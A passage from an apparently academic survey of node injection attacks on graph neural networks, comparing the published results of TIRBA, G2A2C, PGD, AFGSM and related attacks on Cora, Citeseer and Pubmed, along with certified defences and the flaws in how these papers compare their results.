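| Injected nodes | 20 | 50 | 100 | 120 | 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each target separately | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| All targets together | 97.8% | 94.8% | 90.0% | 88.0% | 86.2% |

The first row falls abruptly because $\tilde p$ is the same for every target and drops below one half between 100 and 120 nodes. At 100 nodes it is 0.56, so a paper needs a lead of about 80 points in the vote to be safe, and every target had one. Votes this one-sided would be expected if the random copies contain almost no edges. The collective method helps against large injections, but the older method is better for a handful of nodes, so it is the relevant guarantee for single-node attacks.

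More recent work has improved guarantees against changes to edges between existing nodes. *AuditVotes* (2025) repairs the randomised graphs before classifying them and filters the votes by confidence. It certifies 66.7% of Cora-ML papers against 20 deleted edges, over a third more than the earlier method it builds on, and improves the certificates against added edges about fivefold. A survey from June 2026, *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, still describes certified defences as limited to restricted attack models and modest budgets. For the very small budget of one injected node with one edge, the remaining problem is to provide a guarantee without discarding most of the graph.

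## TIRBA and the comparison of published results (2026)

In July 2026 Lan and Yuan introduced TIRBA, which stands for target-aware interaction-guided reinforcement learning for black-box node injection attacks. Like G2A2C, it attacks a trained victim model, uses advantage actor-critic to learn from the victim's scores, and generates all the features of the new node at once. In Lan and Yuan's tests, TIRBA caused far more misclassifications than G2A2C. PGD, a gradient attack that Ju and colleagues had left out when they compared G2A2C with attacks that use a surrogate, also often beat G2A2C in these tests.

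### How TIRBA differs from G2A2C

G2A2C uses one network to generate the new node's features and another to choose its edge. Lan and Yuan argue that this separation weakens an attack with a tight budget. TIRBA therefore uses a single encoder to combine information about the target, features and edges, and bases both choices on its output. The reward depends on the victim's class probabilities, so the attacker needs score access.

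TIRBA also guides the generator by pulling the generated features towards the average features of the nodes in the class that the victim ranks second for the target. If the victim gives a Cora paper a probability of 0.70 for theory and 0.20 for neural networks, TIRBA pulls the features towards those of the average neural-network paper. This narrows the search, since most of Cora's 1,433 words have little effect on a given prediction.

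A class's most common words don't make a strong attack by themselves. On Cora with a GCN, Chen and colleagues' MostAttr baseline, which uses these words, raised the average share of targets with the label the attacker wanted from 14% to 41%. G2-SNIA raised it to 76%.

TIRBA's last change is to the critic, which compares the target with its neighbours to measure how much the injected node has disturbed the area. Lan and Yuan report that this makes training more stable.

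### Results with one node and one edge

The table gives the misclassification rate of a GCN, in percent. The GCIA attack trains a node generator by contrastive learning, which learns from pairs of similar and dissimilar examples.

| Dataset | No attack | Random | TDGIA | GCIA | G2A2C | PGD | TIRBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 19.80 | 23.66 | 28.60 | 34.52 | 33.10 | 47.97 | 63.80 |
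| Citeseer | 31.60 | 37.00 | 41.22 | 45.60 | 53.70 | 58.60 | 73.98 |
| Cora-ML | 21.50 | 22.83 | 25.84 | 28.26 | 35.21 | 52.38 | 58.93 |
| Pubmed | 23.70 | 62.80 | 70.00 | 77.86 | 81.24 | 69.22 | 88.76 |

On Cora, TIRBA made the GCN misclassify 55% of the papers it had classified correctly before, assuming that the rest stayed misclassified. The next table covers three other victim models. Each cell gives the rates for PGD, G2A2C and TIRBA, in that order.

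| Victim | Cora | Citeseer | Cora-ML | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGC | 48.3 / 38.6 / 69.1 | 59.5 / 53.6 / 74.0 | 55.0 / 36.3 / 60.0 | 66.3 / 71.9 / 81.2 |
| APPNP | 40.2 / 34.1 / 68.7 | 54.5 / 51.4 / 68.3 | 49.6 / 36.7 / 54.9 | 69.3 / 83.2 / 86.8 |
| GAT | 44.8 / 26.5 / 51.1 | 51.2 / 55.5 / 64.1 | 42.5 / 43.1 / 47.0 | 75.0 / 87.8 / 94.0 |

TIRBA had the highest rate in all 16 combinations, 3.7 to 26.3 points ahead of the next-best attack. The largest lead, for APPNP on Cora, is the least reliable. Lan and Yuan's APPNP misclassified 31.4% of Cora papers before any attack, about twice the 15.0% that Zhao and Zhang measured for theirs, and a poorly trained classifier may be unusually easy to attack.

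### What a single edge can test

Lan and Yuan mainly argue that an attacker should choose features and edges together, but an attacker with only one edge has almost no choice about where to put it. Connecting it directly to the target gives the new node's features the most weight in a GCN, so G2-SNIA and TEANI fix that edge. Part of JANUS is also redundant with one edge. Zhang and colleagues raise the odds of connecting to the target's existing neighbours so that the new edges form triangles, but a node with a single edge can't be part of a triangle.

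The choice of edge could still explain some of TIRBA's lead over G2A2C. G2A2C also favours the target's neighbours, and an edge to a neighbour gives the new features only about a quarter of the weight of a direct edge (0.068 against 0.265 in the earlier example). If TIRBA connects to the target more reliably, it would do better even with equally good features. Lan and Yuan could have separated the two effects by fixing the edge for both attacks.

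TIRBA's ablation study, on Cora and Citeseer, removes each of the method's three additions in turn. Removing the pull towards the class average reduced the misclassification rate most, and removing the shared encoder or the critic's comparison also reduced it. So the most valuable addition is the one that depends least on reinforcement learning. An attacker can compute the class averages before training starts, and could also use them in a random search or a surrogate attack. The study didn't test the class average without a policy, so it doesn't show how much the policy adds.

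Lan and Yuan also varied the budgets on Cora and Pubmed. Allowing more nodes or more edges raised the misclassification rate steadily until it levelled off. On Pubmed the rate had little room to rise, because one node with one edge already reached 88.76% on the GCN. Raising the feature budget made the rate level off quickly. In Zhao and Zhang's tests of TEANI on Cora, by contrast, the rate kept climbing between 10 and 50 words. Either TIRBA needs fewer features to be effective, or its budget doesn't restrict the features very much.

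### Fractions of words

The second explanation is plausible because TIRBA generates relaxed features, which can lie between 0 and 1, and penalizes using too many of them. The penalty doesn't guarantee that the final node stays within the budget, or that its features are binary like those of real papers in Cora and Citeseer.

TIRBA pulls features towards a class average, and the closer they get, the more it matters whether the attacker rounds them before querying the victim. A word that occurs in 10% of a class's papers has an average of 0.1. Few words occur in more than half of the papers, so rounding the average to 0 or 1 would leave a paper with almost no words.

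An attacker's gain from fractional feature values depends on what the penalty measures. If the budget is 20 words and the penalty limits the sum of the features, fractions don't help against a linear victim, because the attacker does best by spending the whole budget on the 20 most harmful words. If the penalty limits the length of the feature vector, the attacker can replace 20 whole words with 200 words at 0.32 each. Both vectors have a length of about 4.5, but the second adds up to 64 instead of 20. It would shift the prediction about three times as far if all the words were equally harmful, but the extra words are less harmful, so the gain would be smaller in practice.

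Pubmed's features are continuous, so fractional values are legitimate, but the limit on them looks loose. Injecting a random node raised the GCN's misclassification rate from 23.70% to 62.80%, whereas on Cora, which has a similar average degree, it added only 3.9 points. With random nodes on Pubmed, the rate was also nearly the same for all four victim models, between 61.0% and 63.6%. Pubmed has three classes, so about two thirds of predictions would be wrong if the injected node determined them and was unrelated to the target's topic.

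A random node can dominate in this way if its features are much larger than genuine ones. Suppose the largest value in the data is 1, and a genuine paper has 50 of Pubmed's 500 features at 0.05 and the rest at zero, which gives its feature vector a length of 0.35. A fake paper with 500 values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 would stay within the range of the data, but its feature vector would have a length of about 13, enough to outweigh the features of the target and its neighbours combined. Ju and colleagues had also found Pubmed easy to attack with random features, but their version, with edges chosen by Nettack, reached only 46.7%.

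The Pubmed results are therefore a weak test of how well an attack selects features. PGD, which follows gradients, beat the random node there by only 6.4 points on the GCN and 2.7 on SGC.

### PGD and the case against surrogates

In projected gradient descent (PGD), the attacker changes the injected node's features in small steps along a surrogate's gradient, and after each step moves any value outside the allowed range back to the nearest limit. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, which Lan and Yuan cite for this attack, combines it with randomly chosen edges and uses a three-layer GCN as the surrogate. In those experiments, PGD lowered accuracy on Cora, averaged over all the models tested, from 84.74% to 61.09%, while TDGIA lowered it to 66.86%. TDGIA lowered accuracy more than PGD on ogbn-arxiv and Reddit.

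Ju and colleagues found that G2A2C beat every surrogate attack they tried, and concluded that working without gradients is an advantage. But in Lan and Yuan's results, PGD, a surrogate attack, beat G2A2C in 10 of the 16 combinations. On Cora with a GCN, PGD beat G2A2C by 14.9 points and TDGIA by 19.4 points, so the two surrogate attacks differed from each other more than either differed from G2A2C.

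G2A2C also depended more on the victim's architecture than Ju and colleagues suggested. On Cora, it raised the misclassification rate by 13.3 points on the GCN, 5.5 on the GAT and 2.7 on APPNP. PGD, using a surrogate model, raised it by 28.2, 23.8 and 8.8 points respectively.

PGD's lead may come partly from a looser feature limit. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* uses continuous features, each of which may take any value between the smallest and largest entry in the dataset. If Lan and Yuan kept that rule for Cora, PGD's fake papers could contain any number of words and fractions of words. The Pubmed results fit this explanation. G2A2C, whose features are also continuous there, beat PGD on all four victims by 5.6 to 13.9 points.

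Even so, a surrogate attack can do very well with whole words and a strict limit. Chen and colleagues ran AFGSM under those conditions against a GCN on Cora. They measured how often the victim assigned a label chosen in advance, which lets us calculate a minimum misclassification rate. AFGSM's success rate averaged 75.36% over the seven labels, so it could force an average of $7\times0.7536\approx5.28$ labels per target. At most one of these is the correct label, so on average at least 4.28 of the six wrong labels could be forced. An attacker who picked a wrong label at random for each target would therefore have caused a misclassification at least $4.28/6\approx71\%$ of the time, without querying the victim.

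Ju and colleagues reported 26.3% for AFGSM on Cora with a GCN. Chen and colleagues' strengthened version always connected the node to the target and had a generous word budget, and they attacked only the largest connected part of Cora, with 2,485 papers. These differences added up to at least 45 points, while G2A2C led AFGSM by 10 points in Ju and colleagues' comparison. Their comparison therefore shows that G2A2C beat weak versions of surrogate attacks.

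Queries seem to help when the surrogate is a poor match for the victim, as G2-SNIA's larger leads on TAGCN and GCNII showed. There's little evidence that they help against a GCN attacked through a similar surrogate.

### The published results side by side

As Lai and colleagues point out, G-NIA, G2A2C and G2-SNIA all inject one node with one edge by default. Their results are still not easy to compare because much else varies, as the next table shows. The table includes *Hard Label Black Box Node Injection Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2023), which extends a label-only search for edge edits to injected nodes without learning a policy. Results are for Cora unless otherwise noted. "Wrong" is the misclassification rate before and after the attack.

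| Attack | Access | Attack type | Budget | Feature constraint | Victim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-S2V | Labels | Evasion, one target | One deleted edge | Features unchanged | GCN | 19.0% → 28.8% wrong |
| NIPA | Surrogate | Poisoning, whole graph | 28 nodes, about 160 edges | Graph average plus noise | GCN | 14.6% → 21.0% wrong (Cora-ML) |
| Hard-label injection | Labels | Evasion, whole-graph label | New nodes and their edges | Fixed at the start | Graph classifiers | None on Cora |
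| G2A2C | Scores | Evasion, one target | One node, one edge | Whole words, soft penalty | GCN | 18.4% → 36.3% wrong |
| AFGSM, run by Chen and colleagues | Surrogate | Evasion, chosen label | One node, one edge | Whole words, at most the longest paper's number | GCN | 14.3% → 75.4% with chosen label |
| G2-SNIA | Scores | Evasion, chosen label | One node, one edge | Same as AFGSM | GCN | 14.3% → 76.0% with chosen label |
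| TEANI | Scores | Evasion, one target | One node, one edge | Whole words, typically the average number | GCN | 18.4% → 59.7% wrong |
| QUGIA | Scores | Evasion, whole test set | Nodes equal to 5% of the graph | Copy of the target with a few changes | GCN, GAT and APPNP | 18.5% of correct predictions lost |
| JANUS | Scores | Evasion, one target | One node, one edge | Penalty for distance from real nodes | GCN | 60.7% wrong after the attack |
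| PGD, run by Lan and Yuan | Surrogate | Evasion, one target | One node, one edge | Probably any value in the data's range | GCN | 19.8% → 48.0% wrong |
| TIRBA | Scores | Evasion, one target | One node, one edge | Relaxed values, soft penalty | GCN | 19.8% → 63.8% wrong |

Only two pairs of rows come from the same experiment. AFGSM and G2-SNIA were tested on the same graph and victims with the same word limit, so their near-tie is the most reliable comparison in the table. PGD and TIRBA were tested on the same graph and victim, but perhaps not with the same feature limit.

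The results for G2A2C, TEANI, JANUS, PGD and TIRBA can be roughly compared because they use the same measure, dataset, type of victim, and node and edge budget. However, results for the same attack vary between papers. G2A2C's misclassification rate on Cora with a GCN was 36.3% in Ju and colleagues' paper, 39.1% in Zhang and colleagues' and 33.1% in Lan and Yuan's. Given this six-point range, the results for TIRBA (63.8%), JANUS (60.7%) and TEANI (59.7%) are too close to rank. All three are probably stronger attacks than G2A2C because their rates are much higher, unless looser feature limits explain the gap.

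The ranking also changes with the victim. Against a GAT, TEANI reached 58.0% on Cora and 70.4% on Citeseer, while TIRBA reached 51.1% and 64.1%. Against a GCN, TIRBA was ahead on both datasets. Lan and Yuan cite TEANI but didn't include it in their experiments.

The remaining rows measure different things:

- RL-S2V can't change features at all, and one deleted edge takes away information where an injected node adds it.
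- NIPA's victim trains on the fake nodes and their false labels, and its result covers the whole graph.
- QUGIA can use one fake node against several targets. Liu and colleagues also keep the test nodes out of the training graph and average over three victims.
- The attacks that force a chosen label count some targets that already had it, which is why their clean rate is 14.3%, or one in seven.
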